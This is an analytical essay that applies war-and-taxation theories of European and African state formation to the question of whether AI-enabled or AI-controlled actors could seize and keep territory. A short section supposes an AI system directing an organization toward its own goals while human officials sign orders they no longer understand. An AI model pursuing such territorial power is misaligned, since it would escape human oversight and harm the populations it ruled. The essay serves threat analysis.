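# State formation theory as a test of whether AI could help an actor gain territorial power

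## How war and taxation are said to build states

According to bellicist theory, war and preparation for war built modern states. In outline, European rulers fought each other for centuries and taxed their subjects because the fighting cost more than the rulers owned. Collecting taxes required clerks, ledgers, courts and police, which remained after the wars ended. In 1975 the American sociologist Charles Tilly summarized the idea in a line that political scientists still quote, "war made the state, and the state made war", though the German scholars Otto Hintze and Max Weber had developed versions of it decades earlier.

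Bellicist theory is relevant to artificial intelligence because it is an account of how an actor with some armed force gains lasting control of land and people. AI may make armed force available to actors who could never have raised an army, but they would not necessarily gain territory, revenue and a lasting government as a result.

Scholars have no agreed definition of the state (Rozov 2025). The usual starting point is Weber's definition of it as a community with a monopoly of legitimate physical force in a given territory. Tilly dropped the requirement of legitimacy and defined a state as an organization that controls the main means of violence over the population of a large, continuous territory. State capacity is a state's ability to collect taxes, enforce rules and deliver services across its territory. A state can exist for a long time without much capacity. In *War, Trade, and State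 Formation*, the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt (2007) points out that Europe had territorial states several centuries before it had high-capacity administrations.

The link between the two is extraction, which means taking money, goods or labour from a population to pay for force and rule. It ranges from plunder to regular taxation. Scholars often use taxation to measure state capacity because tax records survive and most other traces of government are hard to compare. The sociologist Miguel Centeno did this for eleven Latin American countries in *Blood and Debt* (1997). This approach can make the argument circular, because if tax revenue is the measure of capacity, "war raises taxes" and "war builds capacity" become the same claim. Luis Schenoni's *Bringing War Back in* (2021) reduced this problem somewhat by counting miles of railway as well as government revenue.

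### Tilly's lord

Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge for protection from it. A government fits that description if it invents foreign threats, or if its own soldiers and tax collectors are the main danger its subjects face. Tilly wrote that the essay contained few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". It is best read as a model, and later statistical tests have given conflicting results on how well it fits Europe.

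The model has four activities, all of which depend on force.

| Activity | What rulers do | What it left behind in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| War making | Eliminate or neutralize rivals outside their territory | Armies, navies and supply services |
| State making | Eliminate or neutralize rivals inside it | Lasting means of surveillance and control |
| Protection | Eliminate or neutralize the enemies of their clients | Courts and assemblies where clients could claim the protection due to them |
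| Extraction | Acquire the means for the other three | Tax offices and accounts |

Tilly's sequence starts with a lord who fights well enough to dominate a sizeable territory. For the next war he needs men, weapons, food, lodging and transport, or the money to buy them, which he has to get from the population he now controls. For a while he can live on conquest, sell off property, or extort money from whoever has capital. In the long run he needs lenders and a regular tax. But rivals in the territory have their own castles and armed followers, and he can't tax successfully until he has crushed, weakened or bought them. By the time he has done so, he employs tax collectors, police, judges and bookkeepers, and with their help he can raise more for the next war than he raised for the last. He has also acquired allies among landlords, merchants or churchmen, who lend him money, supply skills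 or help keep everyone else obedient, and expect protection against their own enemies in return.

Rulers were slow to subdue their local rivals. The Tudor monarchs broke up the great lords' bands of retainers, razed their fortresses, curbed their use of violence to settle disputes and discouraged their tenants from taking part. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began the same work in the 1620s and proclaimed a royal monopoly of force, which the crown took another half-century to achieve. Even then, no king could afford enough officials to govern ordinary subjects directly. Every European government before the French Revolution ruled partly through local magnates, who were indispensable but might join the next rebellion. Governments eventually reduced this dependence by placing their own officials in local communities and creating police forces that answered to the government rather than to a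 local patron, both of which were expensive.

Tilly stresses that rulers did not set out to build states. They wanted to beat or hold off their competitors and enjoy power in a secure territory, and they did not ordinarily foresee that their wars and taxes would produce states. This makes present-day actors harder to judge, because an actor's lack of any plan for a state is no evidence that it won't end up building one.

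### Lane's arithmetic

Tilly borrowed part of his reasoning from Frederic Lane, an economic historian of Venice who treated governments as businesses selling protection, wanted or unwanted. In Lane's example, as Tilly reports it, a prince spends 50 million pounds on an armed force that keeps out foreign enemies and controls his own subjects, and he collects 75 million in taxes. He keeps the remaining 25 million, which Lane called tribute. Some subjects may profit too. A merchant who pays 10 pounds in taxes, and competes abroad with merchants who pay their own princes 15, is 5 pounds better off for living under the more efficient prince.

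Where the surplus goes depends on who owns the government. Lane reasoned that if citizens own it, its managers will tend to hold down both the cost of protection and the tribute. A self-interested monarch will push tribute as high as possible. Managers who own the government themselves, as in a military junta, will also pay themselves well, so costs stay high along with taxes.

Who gains from cheaper force depends on who owns the government. If the prince finds a way to do the same job for 30 million, he now keeps 45 million, and nothing in the arithmetic requires him to lower taxes. In a government owned by its citizens, most of that saving should go to taxpayers.

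Tilly adopted Lane's arithmetic but disliked his vocabulary. Lane calls taxpayers "customers", an odd term for people whose only alternative to paying is to take the consequences. The example also describes a single moment. The prince can spend his 25 million on a palace or on another campaign, and Tilly's sequence continues only if he spends enough of it on the campaign.

### Why expensive wars left large organizations

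Tilly argued that, other things being equal, the more each of the four activities cost relative to the resources available, the larger the organization it left behind. His classic case is Brandenburg-Prussia, which had a small population and an army meant to match those of much bigger neighbours. Paying for that army produced an immense bureaucracy that reached into most of German social life. England had a large, commercial economy to draw on and needed only a relatively small tax administration.

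The kind of tax also matters. Direct extraction, the taxing of people and households, requires records, collectors and some consent. Indirect extraction, the taxing of goods at points such as ports and road crossings, requires much less. Denmark lay at the entrance to the Baltic and could tax passing trade, whereas a ruler with only farmland to tax had to find out who owned it and what it yielded.

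This rule concerns the size of the state apparatus, which is easily mistaken for the state's capacity. Holland had high taxes but a tax apparatus that Tilly found amazingly small. Portugal's effort to shut its merchants' competitors in the spice trade out of the Mediterranean failed but still produced a massive structure, so a large bureaucracy may be left over from a failed effort.

The rule also implies that a ruler who can fight cheaply, or with someone else's money, should leave behind a weaker state. Centeno gives the example of the Spanish Habsburgs, who had silver from the Americas and bankers willing to risk enormous sums on them, and so could fight without imposing tighter fiscal control on their provinces. England had less outside money, so it had to build institutions to raise revenue at home.

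The economic historian Richard Bean gave weapons a larger role in state formation. He argued that the better cannon of the fifteenth century made small forts vulnerable, that large standing armies then became worthwhile, and that large centralized states followed. Tilly thought the dates were wrong. Artillery sieges of fortified cities became normal practice only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and by then engineers had developed low, angled fortifications to withstand cannon. He did accept that these fortifications were so expensive that they favoured rulers with a larger tax base. On that view, a new weapon affects who controls territory mainly through its cost and through which rulers can afford to defend against it.

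### The ratchet

Peace did not usually take rulers back to where they had started. When public revenue and spending jump during a war, they tend to settle afterwards on a floor higher than the old one. Economists have called this the displacement effect, and it is better known as the ratchet. Tilly's main example is Britain in the Napoleonic Wars, when taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income, almost three times the French level. (Modern governments, by the economist Leander Heldring's account, collect and spend up to 40 percent of gross domestic product.)

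Those two British figures show the jump, but a ratchet also requires that revenue not fall all the way back after the war. Centeno offers some evidence of this, writing that the amount of revenue never returned to its prewar level after Britain's eighteenth-century wars. In a growing economy, however, revenue can stay above its prewar level while falling as a share of national income.

Debt explains much of why taxes stay high after a war, since governments must keep paying interest on what they borrowed to fight it. Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522, at 12.5 percent, to fight the emperor Charles V. The royal debt had reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion by the death of Louis XIV in 1715, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. Britain's national debt had passed £700 million by 1815, and according to UK Parliament's *Income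 tax abolished and reintroduced*, the government meant to keep the wartime income tax to bring the debt down.

The British government could not keep its income tax for even a year after the French wars ended. Landowners, merchants, manufacturers and bankers sent almost 400 petitions against the tax, which had existed since 1799. *Resist, or be ruined!* (Harper 2016) reports that the House of Commons voted to end it on 18 March 1816, by a margin of 37 votes. No government brought it back until 1842. The theory places most weight on this kind of tax. *The Triumph and Denouement of the British Fiscal State* (O'Brien 2007) finds that at the start of the wars, British taxes fell mainly on goods and services produced at home, with smaller sums coming from imports and from people's incomes and wealth. War then pushed the government to tax incomes more heavily, but that increase did not outlast the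 peace.

The number of separate taxes also fell. According to *A History of Tax* (Neidle, 2026), it peaked at the end of the Napoleonic Wars and then went through a long decline, even as the British state grew. The ratchet is therefore a tendency in total revenue, and a particular tax may not survive the war that introduced it, especially if taxpayers hate it.

### What subjects got in return

Tilly's model offers an explanation of why parliaments, like the one petitioned in 1816, had power over rulers. A ruler who must extract resources from a population needs at least its grudging cooperation. Where ordinary people resisted hard, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do. Resistance had much more effect when part of the ruling class joined it. The revolution of 1640, in which a large part of the gentry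 turned against Charles I, changed English institutions more than the several popular rebellions under the Tudors did.

The ruler's allies gained power over him in a similar way. His agreements about whom he would protect made him vulnerable to courts and assemblies, and to people who could withdraw their credit, services or expertise.

In Tilly's account, these activities did not necessarily produce liberal states, and the kind of government depended on which activity dominated. Where rulers focused on war making and relatively neglected the other three, as in Spain, soldiers gained a larger and more independent role in politics. Where protection dominated, as in Venice and Holland, oligarchies drawn from the protected classes governed. Where state making in the narrow sense dominated, rulers developed elaborate policing and surveillance, with the Papal States as his extreme example.

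Tilly thought this bargain between rulers and ruled had largely not been repeated outside Europe. Many states formed through decolonization got their weapons and military training from abroad, so their armies developed without the long struggle between rulers and ruled that had constrained European armies. Their officers could dominate every other organization in the country. Tilly's argument is about foreign patrons, but it also applies to any source of force that does not depend on the population, including one that would leave a ruler with no need for subjects.

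### Adaptation and selection

Tilly inherited the idea from a fairly small number of thinkers. In Schenoni's reading, Weber traced the state to the moment when members of a territorial community take up arms against an attacker, like a home guard, and then make the emergency arrangement permanent. Hintze also looked at the organizations that wars leave behind. In 1975 the political scientist Samuel Finer named the central loop the extraction-coercion cycle, in which force secures revenue and revenue pays for more force. *Classical Bellicist Theory* (Schenoni, 2024) describes the same loop as mobilization that triggers taxation and repression.

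Centeno says the loop doesn't start by itself. Rulers tax their own populations in earnest only when they lack easier sources of revenue and the economy produces enough surplus to make the effort worthwhile. He adds that some political organization must exist before the war does, because an army without it falls into chaos and is defeated.

Tilly's position changed over time. In 1975 he claimed that "preparation for war has been the great state building activity", and in his 1985 essay he added the comparison with racketeers. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he gave more weight to cities and their capital, arguing that rulers had to bargain with towns in regions rich in capital and relied more on coercion elsewhere. A 2013 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva criticizes readers for reducing his work to "more war, more state", which is a plausible summary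 of his early writing but a poor one of the 1990 book.

The slogan combines two claims about what war does, and debates over the theory often address only one of them.

In the adaptation reading, war changes the states that fight. Rulers under threat build larger armies and bureaucracies and put pressure on groups that had resisted taxation to pay. Both winners and losers become more capable during the war, and the ratchet effect preserves those gains afterwards. If this is right, researchers should look for the effect by comparing the same state before and after a war.

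In the selection reading, war eliminates states that failed to build what fighting required, but need not change any state much. The survivors look impressive because the others are gone. By Tilly's count, Europe had some five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. Selection would produce such a decline, but the decline doesn't prove selection, since units can also disappear through marriage, inheritance or treaty. States that disappeared also left fewer records, so it is easy to assume without evidence that they lacked whatever the survivors had. Schenoni (2024), in *Overview*, the opening chapter of the same book, also objects that weak states frequently win wars, which makes war an unreliable way of weeding them out.

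Tilly drew on both adaptation and selection. The lord in his account adapts, but Tilly also wrote that before the twentieth century a state that neglected war making was likely to disappear. The theory's founders, Hintze and Weber, seem to have cared much less about selection. Schenoni wrote in 2021 that they never mention it, and in 2024 that they hardly do. According to the publisher's blog post on his book, *Beyond Colonialism* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), the classical theory does not address selection and rests on the idea that victory strengthens states over the long run while defeat weakens them.

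The choice of reading matters a good deal today because states now seldom die, which leaves little room for selection. Adaptation could still happen, but only among rulers who have to tax in order to fight.

### AI-enabled and AI-controlled actors

Two kinds of actor might try to use AI to repeat what Tilly's lord did. An AI-enabled actor is a government, faction, armed group or company whose people use AI to do what once required many more people. An AI-controlled actor is an organization in which an AI system makes the decisions in pursuit of its own goals, though the organization may well have human employees, soldiers or allies. The two could be hard to tell apart from outside, because officials in an AI-controlled organization might keep signing orders that they no longer understood or felt able to refuse.

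Lane's question about ownership is easier to answer for an AI-enabled actor than for an AI system. The actor has a familiar kind of owner, perhaps a single ruler or a group of managers, and one can guess what such people want from a surplus. Lane's scheme does not cover AI systems. A system whose goals required more land and force would behave much like his monarch, but if it mainly needed electricity and computers, governing a population might be an inefficient way to get them.

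Schenoni confines bellicist theory to international wars, because civil wars produce a different type and range of mobilization. A government that uses AI falls within that limit. A faction, an armed group or a company, however, starts out inside someone else's state, and so is more like the lords whom the Tudors and Richelieu disarmed than the rulers who disarmed them.

Each step that Tilly's lord had to take is a point at which an actor of either kind could fail. Is the actor operating under conditions in which war has built states, or conditions more like those of Africa and Latin America, where open land, protected borders, foreign loans and customs revenue may have let rulers get by without building strong ones? Can its machines take ground and then hold it, keeping control of the place and its people over time rather than only denying it to an enemy? Does the territory bring in more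 than it costs to rule? If so, how fast can the actor turn that revenue into more force, and the force into more land? Does it still need the population for taxes, soldiers or skills, and what happens to the people it doesn't need? Will other states let it stay, whether or not they recognize it as the territory's rightful government?

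## How well the theory fits Europe itself

Even in Europe, bellicist theory's claims about territory and revenue need separate tests. The evidence that war enlarged some states and eliminated others is good for how Europe's land was divided but poor for the typical state. There is less evidence that war made states better at raising revenue. That evidence suggests war did so only once winning had begun to depend on money, and mainly where rulers faced little opposition at home.

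### Guns and forts

Many accounts of European state formation start with a weapon. In *War and the Birth of the Nation State*, Bean (1973) argued from economies of scale that cannon made larger forces more advantageous in the fifteenth century. Larger forces fight more effectively but are harder to command, and he thought cannon had increased the advantage of size enough to outweigh the difficulty. Royal revenues did rise steeply at about the right time. Bean cites the Spanish royal treasury, whose income rose from 800,000 maravedis in 1470 to 22 million in 1504. He also admits that nobody knows how many soldiers the lesser lords had kept in their garrisons, so part of the growth in royal armies may be men who had previously served barons.

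Gennaioli and Voth (2012), in a draft of *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, give an example of how devastating the guns could be. The Neapolitan fortress of Monte San Giovanni had withstood medieval sieges of up to seven years, but the artillery of Charles VIII of France breached its walls within hours.

Tilly's objection that effective artillery came too late can be disputed. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* places an "Artillery Revolution" within that war, which ended in 1453. If that is right, artillery came early enough to fit Bean's argument, although the angled fortifications that followed still cut its advantage short.

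Tilly also objected that naval warfare became more decisive in the same period, which could have favoured small maritime powers such as the Dutch Republic. He doubted that states had clearly grown, since Poland and Russia stayed large but loosely organized while the Habsburg Empire broke apart. But he agreed that after about 1500 the princes who managed to create the more expensive kinds of army did conquer new territory.

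The forts also made victory in battle less decisive, because the winning army still had to take one strongpoint after another before it controlled the country. The published version of *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth 2015) quotes the soldier Roger Boyle, who wrote in the 1670s that there were twenty sieges for every battle. The fortress of Besançon cost so much that Louis XIV supposedly asked whether its builders had used gold.

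Anyone who claims that a new weapon will change borders therefore has to show both that it beats existing defences, as Charles VIII's guns did, and that its advantage will last long enough for the attacker to take territory and organize it before opponents find a counter.

### Did states get bigger?

In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), the political scientist Scott Abramson mapped all the European states he could identify between 1100 and 1790. He counted a political unit as a state if it had its own executive, had the capacity to tax, and was not occupied by a foreign power. Lübeck, for instance, enters his data in 1226, when it gained the right to collect taxes and tolls.

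The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, as a bellicist would expect, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than modern Malta. Small states were also more likely to survive. Among states that had lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was roughly a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. Abramson found no change in this pattern during the centuries of new guns and forts.

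His explanation is that before mass conscription a rich city could hire an army. Fifteenth-century Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France and more than twice as much as England. To test whether towns caused small states, he used random swings in temperature, which affected how much grain an area could grow and so how many townspeople it could feed. Where towns grew for this reason, more and smaller states formed, while large territorial states formed in the less urban periphery. The method relies on the strong assumption that temperature affected borders only through towns, but good harvests could also have affected borders by feeding armies.

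In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) matched Abramson's border data with a list of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215 over that period, far less than Tilly's counts would suggest. They thought this count misleading because it gives a bishop's few villages the same weight as France. They instead squared each state's share of Europe's territory and added up the results, which gives the probability that two random places belong to the same state. That probability rose from 0.09 to 0.23.

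These findings are compatible. If one state held 90 percent of a continent and ninety-nine others shared the rest, the typical state would be tiny, but the probability would be about 0.81. So Abramson's figures are the better guide to whether a small state could last, and those of Cederman and colleagues are the better guide to who ended up with the land. But Abramson often counts units within the Holy Roman Empire as independent, and some of them may have survived because the empire protected them. Land is also a poor measure of wealth. Small states clustered in the rich, urban strip from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, so the large states controlled less of Europe's economy than their share of the land suggests.

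Cederman and colleagues classified every transfer of territory to find out whether war caused the concentration. They called a gain war-related if the two states had just fought on opposite sides. By this measure, Prussia grew mainly through war, while France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting. The Habsburgs gained much of their early territory through marriage, and took huge areas from the Ottomans after the siege of Vienna in 1683. The method counts land that a weak state gave up under threat as a peaceful gain, so it probably understates the role of force.

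Across all pairs of states, larger ones gained at the expense of smaller ones, slowly in peacetime and much faster in war. States that had already conquered a lot went on to conquer more, which is the self-reinforcing growth that bellicist theory predicts. This last result disappears when Cederman and colleagues compare each state only with its own past, but it holds up in the equivalent test on pairs of states. They also explain part of Abramson's finding about survival. Large states were more likely to disappear in peacetime, when dynastic unions could absorb them, but in wartime the states that disappeared were mostly small.

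The authors conclude that war "made the surviving units larger", but those larger units need not have been better governed. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from the German lands it occupied that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. It could pay for further conquest without the domestic bargaining and tax collecting that are supposed to build a state.

Even the territorial pattern stopped holding about a century ago. Using a different atlas that runs to 2003, Cederman and colleagues found that concentration stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century and briefly reached 0.37 during the Second World War. After the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, it was down to 0.17, about its level in the early seventeenth century. They suggest nationalism and norms against conquest as reasons for the decline, and neither has much to do with weapons.

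### Towns, marriages and the Church

Some institutions that bellicists attribute to war are older than the wars in question. Spruyt points out that Norman administration and French royal government were already effective in the thirteenth century, before the great changes in military technology. He also argues that Tilly's comparison of states to protection rackets doesn't explain why warlords seldom made themselves kings while kings were weak, or why royal families were remarkably durable. If subjects simply wanted the cheapest protector, many warlords should have succeeded.

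Economic accounts, which Spruyt reviews, can fill some of that gap. As trade revived from the eleventh century on, townspeople wanted uniform weights and coins, written law and secure property, and feudal lords stood in the way of all of them. Kings wanted the same reforms because a commercial economy was easier to tax. Kings and townspeople therefore had good reason to ally against the lords, even without a foreign enemy. Where the towns were very strong, however, as in much of the Holy Roman Empire, they didn't need a king and became small states themselves. This explanation fits Abramson's map well, but it fits Prussia less well, because Prussia had few rich towns and grew by fighting.

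Marriage and inheritance mattered too. The sociologists Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma argue that rulers cared more about their families than about territory, and that states became larger when eldest sons began to inherit everything. The number of dynasties fell from twelve to five between 1300 and 1610. Cederman and colleagues reply that many royal marriages were terms of peace treaties, so war may have caused some of this consolidation.

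The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse goes further back, to the medieval Church. The standard bellicist account, as Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* summarizes it, starts with the fragmentation that followed the collapse of the Carolingian empire in 888. Grzymala-Busse tries to explain why that fragmentation lasted. In her account, popes worked to keep emperors weak, and kings competing with the Church copied its courts, record keeping and methods of taxation. She also argues that war sometimes interrupted the growth of states. *New Perspectives on State Formation*, a review of her book and a similar one by Jørgen Møller and Jonathan Doucette, credits both books with showing how much of the modern state has medieval foundations.

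If she is right, early modern rulers fought their wars using institutions they had partly inherited. That would weaken the claim that war creates administration from nothing, though war could still have enlarged what was there. The inheritance also matters for any new actor, which may have no such institutions unless it captures a working government.

### The states that disappeared

Someone who studies only Britain, France and Prussia will find large armies and growing revenues in all of them, and may conclude that a state needed both to survive. This follows only if the states that disappeared lacked them. Schenoni, drawing on Spruyt, accuses some bellicists of simply assuming that they did. (His own remedy, which he develops from Latin American cases, is to look at what victory and defeat do to a state afterwards.)

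The Swabian League, an alliance of German towns, shows how the assumption can fail. The league had money, and in 1385 it raised more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry, an army to rival any major power's. Three years later it lost to a smaller force at Döffingen. Abramson attributes the defeat partly to slow decision-making, because the league's forty-odd town commissioners had to agree on tactical moves.

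European states also failed so often that a theory drawn from the long-lived ones describes exceptions. According to Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*, the average European state with at least one city lasted less than a century. The United Belgian States lasted from January to December 1790. Both Abramson, and Cederman and colleagues, avoid the worst of this selection problem by including every state they can map. Research on taxation is more exposed because it depends on fiscal records.

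### When money decides wars

Great powers were at war with each other in about 95 percent of the years between 1500 and 1700, but medieval Europe had fought constantly as well, without producing capable states. Gennaioli and Voth explain the difference by how far money affected who won. (They cite China's Warring States period as another case of war without state building, which is doubtful, as Schenoni counts China among the states that war created.)

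In their model, two rulers each decide how much to invest in taking tax collection away from local lords. If they fight, the winner gets both rulers' future revenue, minus what the war destroys. Suppose one ruler collects 60 and the other 40, and war would destroy a tenth of the total, leaving 90. If money doesn't affect who wins, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 45. The poorer ruler gains by attacking, and the richer one has less reason to build up revenue he may lose, so war holds back state building.

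Now suppose that the richer ruler's money gives him an 80 percent chance of winning. He can expect 72 and the poorer ruler only 18, so the richer ruler attacks. Both have a strong reason to raise more revenue. But a ruler whose nobles and provinces resist central taxation may be unable to catch up at any reasonable cost, in which case he is better off if he stops trying.

Gennaioli and Voth tested whether the richer side tended to win, using 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage did not improve its chances. After 1650 it won consistently more often, and its chances were better the larger its advantage was. The earlier battles do not support the claim, made by the sixteenth-century Spanish soldier Bernardino de Mendoza, that victory would go to "whoever possesses the last escudo".

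Gennaioli and Voth then looked at tax revenue per person, measured in days of an urban worker's wages, in seventeen states. In England it rose from 1.5 days' wages in 1500 to 15.5 in 1780, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell slightly. In Poland, where the assembly of nobles could act only by unanimous vote, total revenue fell from half of England's to a twentieth. To measure internal division more generally, they combined a country's area, its ethnic or linguistic diversity and the number of separate states on its territory in 1300. They also calculated how often revenue fell, relative to wages, from one fifty-year period to the next.

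| | Before 1650 | After 1650 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive states | 0% | 12.5% |
| Divided states | 12.5% | 33% |

Where neighbouring countries fought unusually often, revenue grew more slowly in both cohesive and divided states before 1650, but only in divided states after that. This is the most direct evidence that war can hinder state building as well as help it.

The samples are small, however. The comparison that controls for allies and population includes only 38 battles from before 1650 and 215 from afterwards, and the difference between the estimated effects of money in the two periods is smaller than the uncertainty around it. The main regressions on taxation use 53 observations. Gennaioli and Voth say their results are correlations that fit the model and don't establish causation. The evidence that cohesion mattered looks stronger than the evidence for a sharp break in 1650, because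 the pattern appears in several measures of division and has a plausible mechanism. After Prussia seized Silesia in 1740, it suppressed the local estates, replaced tax farmers with salaried officials and more than doubled the province's revenue, whereas Spain never managed anything similar outside Castile.

### Money, numbers or skill

The model's prediction for AI depends on which resource AI makes decisive in war and who has that resource. If AI gave almost any group cheap and effective weapons, money would matter less, and the model predicts that the poor would attack the rich and no one would have much reason to build a state. If victory went to whoever could pay for the most chips, electricity and factories, rich states united enough to tax would have the advantage, as they did in the eighteenth century.

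Venice could turn money into soldiers only while there were soldiers for hire. Machines that did a soldier's work would remove that limit for a small state or a company, though it is uncertain how much of that work robots can do now. Skill might matter most at first, since an actor with better software could coordinate its forces better than the Swabian League did. But rivals can copy or steal software much faster than a seventeenth-century ruler could build a fortress.

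In a real case, the best evidence would come from a series of engagements in which observers knew each side's revenue, manpower and technical ability beforehand and could see which of these factors predicted the winner. It would also help to know how quickly opponents found a counter and what resources that took. One spectacular victory is poor evidence, as the fall of Monte San Giovanni shows. Listing the armed groups that used AI and lasted would be equally misleading without also listing those that used AI and collapsed.

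## What African states show about open land and protected borders

European rulers built tax systems under the threat that a neighbour could take their land if they did not. Sub-Saharan Africa is the best-studied case of what happens when that threat is weak. Since independence, many governments there have kept their states without building much capacity to tax and administer them. An actor that used AI to win power in a similar setting might therefore face much less pressure to build that capacity than bellicist theory assumes.

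The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst made this argument about independent Africa in *War and the State in Africa* (1990). He extended it in *States and Power in Africa* (2000) to the centuries before colonial rule, when the obstacle was open land.

### Open land

Herbst put the population of sub-Saharan Africa in 1500 at about 2 people per square kilometre, against 14 in Europe, 13 in China and 46 in Japan. *Is Africa Different?* (Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato, 2019) cites these figures and explains that armies fought mainly to capture people, because land was plentiful and labour was scarce. They raided the same enemy repeatedly, often without any final surrender, and the winners took captives but gained no new territory to govern. The historian John Thornton compared owning slaves in Africa to owning land in western Europe or China.

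Sparse settlement also made territory expensive to rule. At African densities, a ruler who wanted 10,000 subjects needed about 5,000 square kilometres, a circle with a 40-kilometre radius around his capital. At European densities, a 15-kilometre radius was enough. The African ruler's soldiers and tax collectors therefore had to travel much further to reach the same number of taxpayers, and beyond some distance another village cost more to control than it yielded. Villagers could also move to land he didn't control. Herbst concluded that war gave African rulers little reason to extend an administration across a fixed territory.

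*The Challenge of State-Building*, the opening chapter of the 2000 book, describes three problems for rulers: the cost of extending power, the nature of boundaries, and the design of the state system. The three interact. States can lower the cost of expansion by changing the international understanding of what it means to control territory, according to GSDRC's summary of the chapter, *The Challenge of State Building in Africa*. If other governments agree that whoever holds the capital governs the whole country, a ruler gains the distant provinces without the expense of reaching them.

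War sometimes built states even where land was open. Herbst himself cites a study of the Sokoto Caliphate, in what is now Nigeria, where constant fighting led rulers to create institutions to raise men and supplies and control their subjects.

The land is also filling up. Sub-Saharan Africa adds roughly 300 million people a decade and is on course for some 2.2 billion by 2050, according to African Arguments' *Population Density*. That would be about 90 people per square kilometre, some 45 times the density of 1500. If open land alone explained why African states are weak, they should now be growing much stronger. *Demographic Overstretch* argues that in much of the region the population has outgrown the state's ability to tax, police and educate it. This doesn't refute Herbst's account of the past, since growth may have been too fast for governments to keep up, but it makes his argument about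 borders more important for the present.

### Protected borders

In 1963 the newly founded Organization of African Unity declared any change to the inherited colonial borders illegitimate. Its members had selfish reasons to agree, since most governed groups that might want to secede. Nigeria and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) were large enough to threaten their neighbours, but both faced secessions and so became firm defenders of the rule.

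Herbst wrote in 1990 that no African border had moved against a government's will since independence. Eritrea and South Sudan have become states since then, both after referendums that the government losing the territory had accepted. When Tanzania invaded Uganda in 1979, it removed the dictator Idi Amin but did not annex any territory. Somalia tried to conquer part of Ethiopia, and Libya part of Chad, but both failed against opponents who had foreign help.

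With little risk of conquest, governments could rely on the taxes that were easiest to collect. The average African state in Herbst's data got 20.5 percent of its revenue from tariffs, compared with 12.9 percent for developing countries as a whole and 1.3 percent for industrialized ones. Herbst argues that relying on tariffs was harmful, because heavy controls on trade encouraged smuggling and corruption and led governments to keep their currencies overvalued, which hurt exporters.

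He doubted that anything other than a foreign war would push governments to do better. Taxpayers will accept a steep increase during a war, he reasoned, because a war effort is useless unless it is fully funded. Civil wars don't have this effect, since they seldom threaten the state's existence and they set taxpayers against each other. Pressure from the International Monetary Fund was also a poor substitute, because a government that defied the Fund might suffer badly but its country would still exist.

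Herbst expected some African states to remain "permanently weak". In early modern Europe, stronger and richer neighbours would have absorbed them as poor provinces.

This comparison of two continents cannot separate the effect of secure borders from that of poverty or colonial rule. South Korea and Taiwan, Herbst's examples of modern states that a foreign threat strengthened, also complicate the argument because both had American protection. Evidently, a government with outside support can still build capacity if the threat is serious enough.

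### States in law and states in fact

A government may legally hold a country that it doesn't control in practice. *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982) distinguishes empirical statehood, which is a government's ability to control its territory and people, from juridical statehood, which is recognition by other states.

Jackson and Rosberg argue that Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda did not qualify as states in 1981 by Weber's test of a monopoly of force, yet all four kept their borders and their legal standing. In Zaire, the governing elite misappropriated by one estimate as much as 60 percent of the national budget, and the army could not stop rebels from invading the copper-rich province of Shaba in 1977 and 1978. President Mobutu survived by calling in help from Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States.

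Transkei, one of the "homelands" that South Africa set up for black people under apartheid, was the reverse case. Jackson and Rosberg thought it was as much a state in practice as some other African territories, but only South Africa recognized it. By contrast, Lesotho, a former British territory surrounded by South Africa, was a full member of international society.

They give four reasons why the borders lasted. African nationalists regarded the colonial frontiers as legitimate because they had won their freedom within them. Every government was vulnerable to secession and subversion. International organizations supported their members' sovereignty. Foreign powers seldom intervened uninvited or helped anyone change borders. In 1977, for example, the Soviet Union dropped its ally Somalia and backed Ethiopia after the Somalis seized Ethiopian land.

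African borders may have stayed put partly because no army there was strong enough to move them. Jackson and Rosberg reply that even weak armies crossed borders, and that weakness mattered mainly because it made governments afraid of each other and keen to uphold the rule against changing borders. Their reply is only partly convincing, because overthrowing a hated dictator, as Tanzania's army did, is easier than keeping his country. If military weakness did help keep borders fixed, a government that gained much stronger forces through AI would test the rule harder than any had by 1982.

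### Armies supplied from outside

Protected borders also change what an army is useful for. Tilly warned that armies equipped from abroad would have strong incentives to seize the state. His warning applies most strongly when other states also guarantee the country's borders, because its commanders then face little foreign threat and can gain a great deal at home. The African record is at least consistent with this. Jackson and Rosberg counted more than 41 successful coups in 22 African countries between 1958 and the summer of 1981, though they also blame weak institutions and disaffected elites.

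Whether buying drones would make a government similarly independent of its subjects depends on how it pays for them. A government that uses income tax still needs its taxpayers, much as a Renaissance prince did when he hired mercenaries, but one that uses oil money or gets the drones from a patron does not. Either way, it may need fewer recruits and so have less reason to bargain with the families who would have supplied them.

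Earlier imports of weapons did not lead to conquest. Between 1966 and 1981, the number of sub-Saharan countries with tanks rose from two to eighteen, and the number with field artillery rose from seven to thirty-six. Herbst worried that the growing gap between strong and weak armies would tempt some leaders to attack their neighbours, but he acknowledged that almost all leaders had so far preferred the stability of fixed borders.

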